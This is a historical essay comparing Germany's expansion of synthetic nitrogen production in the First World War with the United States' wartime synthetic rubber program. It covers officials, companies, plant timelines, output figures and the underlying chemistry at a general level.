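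The United States could not simply buy Germany's experience with synthetic rubber, because IG Farben needed the Nazi government's permission to discuss American plants. Synthetic rubber was a main part of the plan for economic self-sufficiency that the government began in 1934, and the government funded and directed the work. It did not allow detailed talks with foreign companies until late 1938. Around the same time, an IG Farben director suggested selling the rubber process to the cartel that controlled natural rubber. Standard's Frank Howard opposed the idea, and his colleagues feared the cartel would suppress the process to protect its own market. German experts then brought tires and test results to American manufacturers until war broke out in 1939.

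That September the partners split up, and Standard received full rights in the United States and in the British and French empires. IG Farben tried to delay handing over the rubber patents, and in 1940 it refused to give Standard information about the equipment it used to make the rubber. So Standard had the legal right to make Buna S but much less of the practical knowledge. It also owned the German coal process, which is closely related to the process for making butadiene from alcohol, but had done little with it. When Standard's president offered the government a version using alcohol in May 1942, he admitted that the company had no commercial experience with it.

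### The American plans of 1940 and 1941

In 1939 Standard described to the military a program that relied on a joint company, which Standard would control and the tire makers would partly own. Standard dropped the plan in the spring of 1940 because it feared an antitrust case. The government took up the question itself after Germany overran Western Europe that May.

In July a federal committee settled on capacity for 100,000 tons a year. It had arrived at that figure by asking companies how much capacity each would like to build and adding up the answers, without working out how much the country would need in a war. The tire manufacturers' association had suggested only 25,000 tons, which Standard called worse than nothing because it would fill the market for specialty rubbers without creating one for tire rubber.

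In the autumn the plan went to Jesse Jones, whose main lending agency was the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Jones told the companies he would consider about $25 million, which would pay for 40,000 tons. They submitted designs by 15 January 1941, and he approved none. When he cancelled the program in February, his deputy, William Clayton, explained that the country had enough rubber "in sight" to last three years. That was an overestimate, since the American stockpile equalled less than ten months of use at the 1941 rate even at its largest, in April 1942.

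After the companies protested, Jones offered four pilot plants that would each have to produce only 625 tons a year. The offer included no money for making butadiene, the step everyone expected to be hardest. In May William Knudsen, head of the government's production office, got the 40,000-ton program restarted. Jones authorized 15,000 tons of butadiene capacity. GR-S is three parts butadiene to one part styrene, so that was enough for about 20,000 tons of rubber, half the target.

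Even that fell behind. In September 1941 Jones's agency ordered Standard to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant at Baton Rouge. Jones later testified that the government had found it could buy butadiene without building the plant, but Field notes that Jones never identified a seller. Standard continued the design at its own expense. The country made 230 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, less than three hours' supply, though that count probably leaves out neoprene.

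Jones clearly delayed the program, but it is harder to say by how much. Field puts the delay in starting the butadiene plants at more than a year. Solo regrets the delay but is more forgiving of the original cut, since the 100,000-ton figure had no better analysis behind it than Jones's $25 million. The processes were unproven, and officials had reason to suspect companies that asked the public to carry all the risk of a new industry.

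If Jones had funded the full plan in November 1940, and construction had taken the 18 to 30 months expected at the time, the plants would have opened between May 1942 and May 1943. They would have supplied about a sixth of what Roosevelt's committee considered essential for 1943. Their main value might have been as a trial, because engineers would have learned which ways of making butadiene gave trouble before the government had to order eight times as much capacity.

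### When the clock started

The table shows how many years passed between the first laboratory success and the loss of supply. It includes ammonia oxidation, which produces nitric acid, because explosives depended on that step too.

| Substitute | First laboratory success | First lasting plant | Supply cut off | Years of prior work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calcium cyanamide | 1895 | 1907 | December 1914 | 19 |
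| Nitric acid from ammonia | 1901 | 1908 | December 1914 | 13 |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia | 1909 | 1913 | December 1914 | 5 |
| Buna S | 1929 | Germany, by 1938; none in the United States | February 1942 | 13 |
| Butyl | 1937 | None | February 1942 | 5 |

The two or three years usually cited for these substitutes therefore cover only the expansion of processes that chemists had already invented. Every substitute in the table had at least five years of work behind it.

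The full count, though, overstates how long the work had to take, because much of the time passed with little urgency. Low rubber prices in the 1930s gave companies little reason to hurry with Buna S, and the German government kept it from American licensees for several years.

Haber-Bosch ammonia is the best guide to how much money and urgency can speed up development, because BASF wanted the process badly and spent heavily from the start. The company still needed 50 months to get from a working apparatus to a working factory. Money helped most with the catalyst, since Mittasch could run 24 reactors at once. It helped less with the steel tubes, because nobody knew that hydrogen would destroy them until two had burst, or that the double-walled reactors would buckle until they had run for a while. A country that had only a laboratory demonstration when its supply stopped would probably need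 about six to seven years, four to build a working factory and two or three to expand production. This estimate rests on one company's peacetime experience, and a government at war might move faster by accepting more explosions.

In 1942 the United States had a finished recipe for synthetic rubber but no tested way to make butadiene in quantity, so its program had to do some of the development work that Germany had finished for ammonia by 1914.

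## How Germany expanded nitrogen production, 1914–1918

When war began in August 1914, nobody had planned to use Germany's nitrogen factories for munitions. The army even called up chemists from the dye companies. On 13 August the War Ministry set up an office for raw materials under Walther Rathenau, of the electrical company AEG. Late that month Bosch told Haber, who was working with the ministry, that he didn't expect Oppau to expand significantly beyond BASF's prewar plan any time soon. That plan was to reach 130,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year by the end of 1915, all of it for farmers.

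### From the Marne to a contract

The government acted only after the army's failure on the Marne. On 30 September it founded a company to buy chemical raw materials and organize their use, and at the company's first meeting officials pressed Bosch for more ammonia. The next day Emil Fischer, an organic chemist, reported to Rathenau's office on the nitrogen supply. He recommended using the Haber-Bosch process on a large scale and converting the ammonia into nitric acid, although the conversion method was far from perfect. He and Haber also warned that nitric acid would soon run short.

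In October Bosch promised the army that an enlarged Oppau would meet much of its needs by the following spring. BASF still calls this the "Saltpeter Promise". According to O'Connor's *Arsenal Of Chemistry* (2014), Bosch promised 5,000 tons a month of "white salt", or synthetic saltpetre, rising later to more than 7,000.

One ton of ammonia yields at most five tons of sodium nitrate, so the first 5,000 tons a month would take about 1,000 tons of ammonia, or 33 tons a day. Oppau was already making almost that much. To keep his promise, Bosch needed extra ammonia less than he needed a large plant for turning ammonia into nitrate, which BASF had never built. The 5,000 tons was only a quarter of the 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate that explosives makers needed in November 1914.

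Haber drafted a contract between the state and BASF on 24 October. A final version was ready in mid-November, but the two sides reopened it to add further expansion, probably because Germany was losing its Chilean nitrate. By mid-January 1915, four months after the Battle of the Marne, the contract was ready to sign, and the state had raised its subsidy from four million marks to six million. Fischer had urged Bosch to start building before the government settled the terms.

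### Turning ammonia into acid

Ammonia oxidation takes place in three steps:

4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

3NO₂ + H₂O → 2HNO₃ + NO

The manufacturer mixes ammonia with at least nine times its volume of air and passes the mixture over a hot catalyst. The surplus air prevents explosions. Once started, the reaction gives off enough heat to keep the temperature near 900°C. A good catalyst turns 96 to 98 percent of the ammonia into nitric oxide. With a poor one, much of the ammonia burns to ordinary nitrogen and water, and the fixed nitrogen is lost. The nitric oxide then reacts with more oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide, which dissolves in water as nitric acid. This last step also releases some nitric oxide, which reacts with oxygen to form more nitrogen dioxide. Each molecule of ammonia can give one molecule of acid, so a ton of ammonia makes at most 3.7 tons of acid.

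The existing German plants used platinum catalysts, and most platinum came from the Ural Mountains in Russia, now an enemy. BASF happened to have a substitute because Mittasch, who had found the iron catalyst for making ammonia, had been working on oxidation since early 1914. In July he and Christoph Beck produced a catalyst of iron oxide with a small amount of another substance, and BASF also found that iron with bismuth worked well. Travis's *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (2015) credits this work with enabling Bosch to make his promise in October.

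The acid was also too weak. TNT makers need concentrated acid, because water makes it harder to attach the later nitro groups. Dissolving nitrogen dioxide in water gives dilute acid, and boiling can concentrate it only to 68.5 percent, because at that strength the acid and water boil away together. Until well into 1915, manufacturers got round this by turning the dilute acid into sodium nitrate with soda and drying the salt. They then treated it with concentrated sulphuric acid, as they had previously done with Chilean nitrate.

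BASF avoided this indirect route by using a tower filled with packing rings. Nitric acid of 50 to 60 percent and strong sulphuric acid trickled down the tower while steam rose from the base. The sulphuric acid held back the water, and concentrated nitric acid left the top as vapour. The new method also used less sulphuric acid.

BASF began making nitric acid from ammonia in May 1915, a month or two later than Bosch had promised. Bosch at first refused to share BASF's results but later agreed to, and the chemical company Bayer was using an iron oxide catalyst at its Leverkusen works the same year.

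Hoechst, another of the large dye companies, stayed with platinum and became the largest producer. It tried asbestos coated with platinum, then platinum diaphragms, then a narrow platinum tube, but none was completely successful. In February 1918 it opened a plant that used platinum gauze, and by the end of the war it had 252 converters, each with a 20-inch gauze. One man per shift could supervise them all. Travis suggests that platinum may have become easier to get after the armistice with Russia in December 1917.

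By 1918 Hoechst was making 375 tons of nitric acid a day and BASF 140, both counted as pure acid. Hoechst used ammonia from both BASF and the cyanamide works at Knapsack. A ton of TNT takes at least 0.83 tons of acid to make, so the two companies could have supplied enough acid for almost 19,000 tons of TNT a month. In late 1914 the army had said it needed 12,000 tons of explosives a month.

### Why the state paid for cyanamide as well

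The cyanamide makers also wanted state money. Soon after war broke out, Nikodem Caro, whose company Bayrische Stickstoffwerke ran the hydroelectric works at Trostberg in Bavaria, asked Fischer for enough electric power to at least quadruple production. He had a good case, though BASF's managers had publicly dismissed cyanamide as little better than dark muck. Several factories had used the process for years, the equipment was much simpler than BASF's high-pressure reactors, and Trostberg was already turning some of its cyanamide into ammonia and then into nitric acid.

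Both ammonia and cyanamide had advocates with financial interests in them. Haber, who advised the ministry on chemicals, earned a royalty on BASF's ammonia. Karl Helfferich, who took charge of the imperial treasury in December 1914, sat on the board of Deutsche Bank, which had invested heavily in cyanamide. Rathenau preferred cyanamide, mainly for farms. After quarrelling with Haber and Fischer in October, he took over the planning of nitrogen supplies.

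On 5 March 1915 the treasury commissioned Caro's company to build and run two state-owned cyanamide works, at Piesteritz on the Elbe and at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. The American government later made a similar arrangement for its rubber plants. Both works were producing by the end of the year, and Piesteritz began large-scale production in early 1916. Getting from commission to production took about ten months, whereas BASF had needed 50 to get from a laboratory apparatus to the Oppau works. Caro's engineers were faster because they could copy a factory that was already running.

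Rathenau resigned the same month, and Fischer and Haber then secured generous terms for BASF. The government therefore backed both the cyanamide and Haber-Bosch processes, partly because different officials had different favourites. Travis thinks the cyanamide orders were sound even allowing for vested interests, since Haber-Bosch ammonia was not yet important in early 1915. The orders also gave the treasury a fallback if BASF failed to deliver, whether or not anyone saw them that way.

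Hoechst also invested in cyanamide. In November and December 1914 it bought almost half the shares in the Knapsack works, which gave it priority access to the plant's output. Knapsack grew from 60 workers to 400 during 1915, and the War Ministry approved another expansion in 1916.

Some of the parallel investment failed. An electric-arc plant at Muldenstein, near Bitterfeld, made a small amount of nitric acid and closed early in 1917, mostly for lack of brown coal to power it. A cyanamide works at Groß-Kayna produced little because of technical problems. The successful cyanamide works, like the arc plant, needed enormous amounts of electricity, and power shortages cut their output. They also needed many workers, who broke up lime and coke with sledgehammers and, until mechanical hammers arrived, cyanamide ingots as well.

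### Oppau grows

Oppau stopped making fertilizer in late 1914 and sent its ammonia to the munitions makers. The table shows its wartime ammonia output.

| Date | Tons of ammonia a day |
| --- | --- |
| Autumn 1913 | 20 to 30 |
| January 1916 | 80 |
| September 1916 | about 165 |
| Early 1917 | 250 |
| 1918 | 250 |

BASF had planned an increase in ammonia output at least as large as that of 1915 before the war. It intended to make 130,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year by the end of 1915, which would have taken about 90 tons of ammonia a day, since ammonium sulphate is about a quarter ammonia by weight. In January 1916, a year after the contract, Oppau was making 80. The contract had given Germany a nitric acid plant, and it may have kept the expansion on schedule while the army was taking men and materials. Ammonia output rose beyond the prewar plan in 1916, when it tripled.

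BASF got much of the increase from larger equipment. Engineers widened the reactors from 500 to 800 millimetres inside and lengthened them from eight metres to twelve, giving each nearly four times the volume. Nobody could yet make a twelve-metre vessel in one piece, so the engineers bolted together two six-metre sections. By September 1916, ten of these reactors were making 5,000 tons a month. Each made about 17 tons a day, more than half the whole works' prewar daily output.

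More ammonia also required more hydrogen. BASF made hydrogen by blowing steam over red-hot coke, which gives a mixture of equal volumes of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. In 1915 it introduced at Oppau a second treatment that its chemist Wilhelm Wild had developed with Bosch before the war:

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

More steam reacts with the carbon monoxide over an iron-chromium catalyst at 350 to 450°C, producing carbon dioxide and extra hydrogen. This yields up to twice as much hydrogen from the same coke. Water at 25 atmospheres then washes out the carbon dioxide, and compressors bring the remaining gas to 200 atmospheres for the ammonia reactors.

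### Leuna

Oppau is on the Rhine near the French border, within range of French aircraft. The French first bombed it on 27 May 1915, the month it began making nitric acid, in what Travis calls the first strategic air raid. At the end of the year Bosch began lobbying the government to pay for another ammonia works far inland. The site was at Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany, out of the bombers' range and close to water, brown coal and gypsum. Politics may also have influenced the choice, because Leuna was in Prussia, where the state placed all the large new nitrogen works of the war.

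Helfferich wanted the state to own Leuna, as it owned Piesteritz and Chorzów, but BASF refused. On 10 April 1916 they agreed that BASF would pay for construction with the help of subsidies, and that the state would buy all the output. American visitors to Oppau in June 1919 heard that the government had advanced more than 200 million marks towards the ammonia plant there, over thirty times the subsidy in the first contract. That figure probably includes later extensions, and wartime inflation had reduced the value of the mark.

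Construction at Leuna began on 19 May 1916. At the end of August, during the costly battles of Verdun and the Somme, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over leadership of the army and demanded two or three times as much war production. On 20 September Hindenburg's office asked the chancellor to take nitrogen from farmers and give it to the army. According to his letter, Germany was producing 8,000 tons of ammonia a month from coke ovens, 5,000 at Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide.

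Officials met Haber and Caro in Berlin the same day. They estimated that the country needed another 6,000 tons of nitrogen a month and that this "cannot be achieved by one process alone". A new cyanamide plant near Trostberg might add 1,500 tons, and expanding the Chorzów plant might add 800. Haber expected another 2,000 from Leuna by the end of 1917. Even if every project succeeded, they would add only 4,300 tons.

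BASF built the Leuna ammonia works in eleven months, despite coal shortages and the severe winter of 1916–17. The first wagons of ammonia left on 27 April 1917 according to Travis's lecture, or 28 April according to his book. They went to Ludwigshafen, where BASF turned the ammonia into nitric acid and ammonium nitrate.

The production target for BASF's Leuna works rose repeatedly during construction. The first plan was for 30,000 tons of ammonia a year, or 36,000 in some accounts, and BASF soon raised it to 75,000. The target rose to 160,000 tons in December 1916, under Hindenburg's program, and to 240,000 in July 1918. A British mission that inspected the German chemical industry in February 1919 reported that Leuna was making 400 tons a day by the end of the war.

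That rate of 400 tons a day would have required a capacity of 146,000 tons a year, but Travis reports that Leuna's extension to 160,000 tons a year was not in service when the war ended. Without it, Leuna could have made only about 205 tons a day. Perhaps part of the extension was already running, or the mission counted planned output.

### How much nitrogen this came to

By the mission's estimate, Oppau and Leuna together made 650 tons of ammonia a day in the last months of the war. Travis puts cyanamide output at close to 600,000 tons a year, twenty times the 1914 level. Piesteritz made 175,000 tons of that, Chorzów 150,000, Knapsack 140,000, Trostberg 75,000 and a works at Waldshut, near the Swiss border, 60,000.

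Ammonia is 82 percent nitrogen by weight, and the German cyanamide of 1913 was about 20 percent. With these figures, the 1918 rates can be compared with the imports Germany lost.

| Source | Product (tons a year) | Nitrogen in it (tons a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haber-Bosch ammonia, 1918 rate | 237,000 | 195,000 |
| Cyanamide, 1918 rate | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Both, 1918 rate | | 315,000 |
| Chilean nitrate, imported in 1913 | 750,000 | 116,000 |

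At these rates the two processes were fixing 2.7 times as much nitrogen as Germany had imported from Chile, and more than the 222,500 tons it had used from all sources in 1913. The true ratio was probably lower, because Travis describes the 600,000 tons in his book as capacity that the works may not have reached, and the Leuna figure may be too high for the reason just given. If Leuna made only 75,000 tons of ammonia a year, and the cyanamide factories contributed no more than they had in September 1916, the total was about 183,000 tons of nitrogen, still more than 1.5 times the lost imports. Some of the gain also replaced lost output from coke ovens, which made 448,000 tons of ammonium sulphate in 1913 but only 313,000 in 1916, because their ammonia depended on how much coke the country made.

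Even on the lower estimate, the two processes were fixing about twenty times as much nitrogen as in 1913. *Nitrogenous Fertilisers in Germany* (Strotmann, 2021) describes the result as an almost entirely new domestic industry, which is fair regarding its size but not its technology.

By the same arithmetic, the new plants had made up for the lost imports by roughly early 1917. At the rates in Hindenburg's letter, Oppau and the cyanamide works were fixing 96,000 tons of nitrogen a year in September 1916, or 83 percent of the 1913 imports from Chile. Once Oppau reached 250 tons of ammonia a day, the total would have been about 121,000 tons, more than the 1913 imports, if the cyanamide works kept up their output through a winter of power cuts. If their output fell modestly short, Leuna's first deliveries in April would have covered the gap. Germany therefore took a little over two years from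 the Battle of the Falkland Islands to replace the nitrogen it had bought from Chile, starting with working plants for every step.

### Did Haber-Bosch save the munitions supply?

Many people have credited the Haber-Bosch process alone with keeping the German army supplied. The chemist Otto Hahn later recalled Max Planck saying, at a 1935 memorial meeting for Haber, that Germany would have collapsed in the first three months of the war without Haber's discovery. Herbert Levinstein, a British chemical manufacturer, thought it would have collapsed after the Marne. Lord Moulton, who ran Britain's explosives supply, claimed that Germany had waited to go to war until the "Haber factories" were ready.

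The dates rule out all three claims. Oppau was still making fertilizer in the first months of the war, and BASF made no nitric acid from its ammonia until the tenth month. In August 1914 Bosch told the War Ministry's adviser that he expected no early expansion, so Germany's leaders are unlikely to have been waiting for Haber's factories.

DPMA, the German patent office, still claims that the army would soon have been defenceless without BASF's ammonia, and that BASF made over 500,000 tons of it a year for munitions. BASF's two ammonia works, Oppau and Leuna, could not have made half as much even at their 1918 rate. The patent office may have mistaken the weight of a finished product for the weight of ammonia. Travis cites 500,000 tons as Oppau's 1917 output of an ammonium salt, which his source called sulphate and he thinks was more likely nitrate. Sulphate fits the ammonia supply better,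 because 500,000 tons of it contains about 129,000 tons of ammonia, which the two works might have made between them that year. The same weight of nitrate would have taken 212,000 tons.

According to Hindenburg's figures, the Haber-Bosch plant at Oppau supplied 28 percent of German ammonia in September 1916, cyanamide 27 percent and coke ovens 45 percent. Most of the coke-oven ammonia went to farms, so the explosives makers probably relied on Oppau and the cyanamide works about equally. O'Connor similarly estimates that nearly half of Germany's munitions came from the Haber-Bosch process, but still concludes that the war effort would have failed without it.

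In *Fixation of Atmospheric Nitrogen* (1928), Ernst, who worked at the American government's nitrogen laboratory, thought the war could not have lasted four years without nitrogen from the air, whatever process was used to fix it. Ernst added that even with this nitrogen, Germany had to leave its farms short of it.

The case that Germany needed Haber-Bosch is stronger for the later years of the war. Harold Hartley, who took part in the British mission of 1919, thought Germany probably could not have fought on after 1916 without it. To replace Oppau's ammonia in the autumn of 1916, the government would have needed twice as much ammonia from cyanamide, when it was already short of power and labour. By 1918 BASF's two works were fixing about 60 percent of the nitrogen that German factories took from the air. In 1915, by contrast, BASF promised the army only a quarter of the nitrate that explosives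 makers had needed in one month of autumn 1914.

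## How the United States built a synthetic rubber industry, 1942–1945

In April 1942 the American government raised its synthetic rubber target to 800,000 tons a year, most of it GR-S. The hard part was finding enough butadiene, and officials, oil companies and farm-state senators spent much of that year arguing over what to make it from.

### How GR-S is made

Butadiene, which makes up about three-quarters of GR-S by weight (the rest is styrene), is a gas whose molecule has four carbon atoms in a row and two double bonds:

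CH₂=CH–CH=CH₂

In polymerization, small molecules like this one join end to end into long chains. A free radical, a molecular fragment with an unpaired electron, starts a chain by attaching to one molecule. This opens a double bond and leaves an unpaired electron at the far end, where the next molecule attaches. A styrene molecule weighs nearly twice as much as a butadiene molecule, so the finished chain has about six butadiene units for every styrene unit. Each butadiene unit keeps one double bond. Tire makers need those bonds because sulphur attaches there during vulcanization and ties the chains together.

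Manufacturers ran the reaction in soapy water. They pumped butadiene, kept liquid by pressure, and styrene into a stirred vessel with nearly twice their weight of water. The soap broke the oily liquids into droplets and formed much smaller clusters, where most of the chains grew. A little potassium persulphate supplied the free radicals. The water carried away the heat of the reaction and kept the mixture thin enough to pump.

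At about 50°C the reaction took roughly half a day. Operators stopped it when about three-quarters of the ingredients had reacted, because beyond that point the chains began to link sideways into a mass too tough for factories to process. They drew off the leftover butadiene and styrene and reused them, leaving a milky liquid much like the latex from a rubber tree. Adding salt and acid stopped the soap from keeping the rubber particles apart, so they clumped into crumbs, a step called coagulation. Workers then washed and dried the crumbs and pressed them into bales.

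American planners counted rubber in long tons and butadiene in short tons of 2,000 pounds, and assumed that 100 tons of butadiene would make about 110 tons of GR-S. A butadiene shortage therefore cut rubber output by slightly more than the missing tonnage.

### Petroleum or alcohol

Conant and colleagues attached a short account of the chemistry to their report of September 1942. Butane, which is plentiful in natural gas, has four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms. Butylene, a by-product of refining, has eight hydrogen atoms, and butadiene has six. Making butadiene from petroleum or natural gas therefore means removing hydrogen:

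C₄H₁₀ → C₄H₈ + H₂

C₄H₈ → C₄H₆ + H₂

Both steps need high temperatures and, in practice, a catalyst. American refiners had obtained some butadiene without a catalyst, as a by-product of heating oil to about 1,300°F (700°C). That method yielded so little butadiene per ton of oil that the plants would have been enormous, and the heat soon wore out the equipment.

The other starting material was ordinary alcohol. The chemical company Carbide and Carbon used two steps. It removed hydrogen from some of the alcohol to make acetaldehyde, then combined the acetaldehyde with more alcohol:

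C₂H₅OH → CH₃CHO + H₂

C₂H₅OH + CH₃CHO → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O

Oil companies disagreed about whether to make butadiene from butane or butylene. Butylene was scarce, and refiners also needed it for high-octane aviation gasoline. At a meeting in January 1942, some companies proposed using butane and leaving the butylene for aviation gasoline. Standard Oil of New Jersey and its allies replied that the money would be better spent on new refinery units that made more butylene, which the government could then shift between rubber and fuel as the war required. Both sides owned patents on what they recommended. Solo points out that the government had no body of its own able to judge between them. Standard's process became the main one.

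The case for making butadiene from alcohol was stronger than its small place in the early plans suggests. Factories in Russia, Poland and Germany had done it for years, and the plants were simpler than those using petroleum and needed fewer scarce parts. The United States had well over a billion bushels of surplus wheat, and its whisky distilleries had idle capacity. The main argument for petroleum was that it would make cheaper rubber, which mattered to companies that hoped to sell rubber after the war. Solo thinks price should hardly have counted in 1942, since the grain was already in store and had few other uses.

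Even so, in April 1942 the plans gave alcohol only 40,000 tons out of roughly 700,000, and even that alcohol was to be made from petroleum. Officials said the country was short of alcohol. Senator Guy Gillette of Iowa held hearings from March to July on whether monopolies were blocking the use of grain. In early May the War Production Board raised its estimate of the country's alcohol capacity from 280 million gallons a year to 540 million. By the end of the month it had raised alcohol's share of the program to 220,000 tons of butadiene, nearly a third of the total. Jesse Jones, who said he had "thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it," later gave the Gillette committee all the credit.

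Other inventors and companies had trouble getting a hearing. In May, Chaim Weizmann, who had helped the British munitions effort as a chemist in the First World War and would later become president of Israel, came to Washington with Churchill's encouragement. He offered a process for making very pure butadiene from grain. The government's advisers told him that purifying butadiene was not a particular problem, but purification remained a major problem throughout the war. The advisers may have been right to reject his process, but Solo found no sign that anyone qualified ever evaluated it.

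Congress lost patience and on 22 July passed a bill to create a separate rubber agency, with first call on scarce materials, to make enough rubber from farm or forest products for civilians as well as the armed forces. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August. He argued that steel and copper for rubber plants had to come out of the supply for ships, tanks and shells, and that pleasure driving could not justify this. He also warned that a drought might shrink the grain surplus, although by his own figure the existing program would use only about 100 million bushels. In the same message he appointed Baruch's committee to establish the facts.

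### What the Baruch committee found

After five weeks, Conant and his colleagues on the committee concluded that every process in the program would eventually work, but that no large plant was finished and many had not been started. They were much more critical of how the program was run. Several agencies had overlapping powers, and the committee could not find out who had made many of the decisions of the previous eight months. A $600 million industry relied on one part-time technical adviser, Edward Weidlein, and on committees drawn from the companies.

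Jones's testimony, which Solo reprints at length, supports the complaint. When asked who chose among processes, Jones named Weidlein, then his own deputy Stanley Crossland, then himself, and added that he knew nothing about the technical side. The Gillette committee had earlier asked him how the program's size was set, and he answered that he had suggested 600,000 tons, then 700,000, then 800,000, and that the War Production Board had approved each figure.

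In February 1942 the Soviet government offered to exchange engineers and production data with the United States, but Weidlein, who received the offer, set it aside. The committee thought that if the United States had accepted, plants using the Russian process might already have been well on the way to completion.

Its recommendations for the synthetic program were as follows:

- The government should not replace any process already chosen. It could add new projects but not substitute them for old ones.
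- One Rubber Administrator, under the War Production Board, should have full authority over research, construction and operation, with a proper technical staff.
- The government should raise planned capacity to about 1.1 million tons a year: 845,000 of GR-S, 132,000 of butyl, 69,000 of neoprene and 60,000 of Thiokol, a rubber-like material for retreading car tires.

The committee ruled against changes and advised the future administrator to "bull the present program through" because it expected the crisis in 1943, and a new process, however good, would deliver after that. It had looked at many alternatives, including "quick butadiene", a process refiners were promoting that would use idle refinery equipment to crack light oils at high temperature. The committee accepted 100,000 tons of this as an addition to the program but refused to let it replace anything.

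The rule also locked in a choice that the committee itself had doubts about. The committee listed the early neglect of alcohol among the government's past mistakes, yet it left about two-thirds of the butadiene to come from petroleum and natural gas. The table shows the plan that the rule froze, in tons of GR-S a year.

| Source of butadiene | Planned GR-S |
| --- | --- |
| Alcohol | 242,000 |
| Butylene (Standard's process) | 283,000 |
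| Butylene and high-temperature cracking combined | 93,500 |
| Butane | 66,500 |
| High-temperature cracking | 20,000 |
| Total | 705,000 |

Solo objects that the committee never asked how much rubber was worth having. The first 200,000 tons might decide the war and the 800,000th ton might do nothing, yet both needed steel from the same supply. This is a little unfair, because the committee did say that the extra 140,000 tons of GR-S were for car tires in 1944. It also wanted to postpone one of the added plants by six months, by which time it expected steel to be easier to get. But it did not compare those tires with other uses of the steel.

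A week after the report, Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, to the new office of Rubber Director. The committee had preferred someone from the rubber industry. Jones's Rubber Reserve Company still handled construction, as the committee had recommended, so Jeffers mainly worked on getting parts and materials for the plants. Field thinks he probably brought forward large-scale production but worsened coordination with the rest of the war economy.

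### Building the plants

The four largest tire makers had each designed their own polymerization plant, but in May 1942 the Rubber Reserve Company ordered a standard design for all new ones, chiefly to save scarce materials. The design was a compromise between four technical groups, and nobody had ever run such a plant. The committee let the decision stand but wanted one standard plant rushed to completion so that engineers could learn from it. It also wanted the four companies to be free to expand using their own designs, hoping that rivalry would improve the process.

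Tire companies built the first polymerization plants near their tire factories, where the same chemists could supervise both. As the program grew, new plants went up near the butadiene works, because rubber was cheaper to ship than its ingredients.

The patents took longer to settle than the designs. Owners licensed their inventions for use in the government's plants, usually for a fixed royalty that they divided among themselves. Companies that joined the GR-S agreements got free licences and had to share technical information in return, but in practice sharing was slow. Under a July 1942 agreement, only the Rubber Reserve Company could tell smaller tire makers how to compound GR-S, or mix it with other ingredients, and it did not do so for six weeks. Standard's own GR-S patents were in dispute until 1943 because the government had seized them as German property. Solo also thinks the agreements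 gave companies less reason to invent anything better, since they would earn little extra from it. This would have hurt mainly the later industry, not the wartime plants.

According to Field, about half of the roughly $700 million the government invested went into butadiene plants and about a quarter into polymerization. One butadiene plant needed more than 600 engineering drawings.

The plant at Institute, West Virginia, was one of the fastest. Construction began in April 1942, when Carbide and Carbon held the government's entire allocation for butadiene from alcohol. The first unit produced butadiene nine months later, in January 1943. A neighbouring plant turned the butadiene into GR-S. Germany's state cyanamide works had taken about ten months, and both projects relied on chemistry that factories elsewhere already used.

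Field's timeline puts the first alcohol plant, almost certainly Institute, in service in February 1943. The timeline allows a comparison between the two kinds of plant. The last column of the table divides each plant's output by what it would have made at its rated capacity from the month it opened to the end of June 1944.

| Starting material | In service | Rated capacity (tons of butadiene a year) | Output to June 1944 (tons) | Output as share of rated capacity |
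| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | February 1943 | 80,000 | 151,190 | 133% |
| Petroleum | April 1943 | 30,000 | 22,210 | 59% |
| Petroleum | May 1943 | 15,000 | 20,600 | 118% |
| Alcohol | July 1943 | 80,000 | 95,380 | 119% |
| Alcohol | August 1943 | 60,000 | 74,800 | 136% |
| Petroleum | February 1944 | 100,000 | 18,180 | 44% |
| Petroleum | April 1944 | 50,000 | 3,580 | 29% |
| Petroleum | August 1944 | 55,000 | | |

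Field labels these as long tons, but they are probably short tons, since the alcohol plants' 220,000 tons of capacity is exactly what the committee's 242,000 tons of GR-S would require. The comparison is misleading for the two petroleum plants that had been open only a few months, because new plants start slowly, but it is fair for the first petroleum plant, which after fifteen months had still made little more than half of what it should have. All three alcohol plants passed their rated capacity within about a year.

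The petroleum plants were late partly because they were more complicated and needed boilers, valves, pumps and heat exchangers that the rest of the war program also needed. Some also had to wait for other plants to supply their butylene. The new refinery units that were to make it belonged to the aviation gasoline program, which was also behind schedule and competed for the same engineers. The committee had looked into this conflict in 1942 and decided that, with good administration, it "need not become serious". In progress reports from February 1943 on, the Rubber Director repeatedly blamed the conflict for cuts and delays.

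Alcohol eventually eased the conflict over butylene. In July and August 1944, when aircraft were flying more missions over Europe than planners had forecast, the Rubber Director gave up butylene for aviation gasoline because the alcohol plants could make up the lost butadiene. Standard had promised that butylene would let the government switch between rubber and fuel. The government did eventually switch, but it used spare capacity in the alcohol plants, which Standard's program had originally left out.

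### Output, year by year

| Year | GR-S (long tons) | Butadiene from alcohol (short tons) | Butadiene from petroleum (short tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | 3,721 | | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 129,685 | 27,750 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 361,731 | 195,874 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | | |

The butadiene figures come from Solo, who puts 1943 GR-S output at 181,470 tons, less than half a percent below the figure in the table. For 1944, the rubber and butadiene figures imply that each short ton of butadiene yielded 1.20 long tons of GR-S, compared with the 1.10 that planners had assumed. At three parts butadiene to one part styrene, a short ton of butadiene can make at most about 1.19 long tons. Baled GR-S also contained some soap residue, so 1.20 is possible, but only if almost nothing was wasted. The 1944 rubber figure may be slightly high, or the butadiene figure slightly low.

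The claim in American Affairs that production exceeded a million tons in 1945 is harder to support. Even at the full capacity the committee recommended, the butyl and neoprene plants would have added 201,000 tons to that year's GR-S, for a total of about 957,000. Thiokol would not have made up the difference, because the government suspended that program in March 1943 and later cancelled it. A million tons is closer to the plants' planned capacity.

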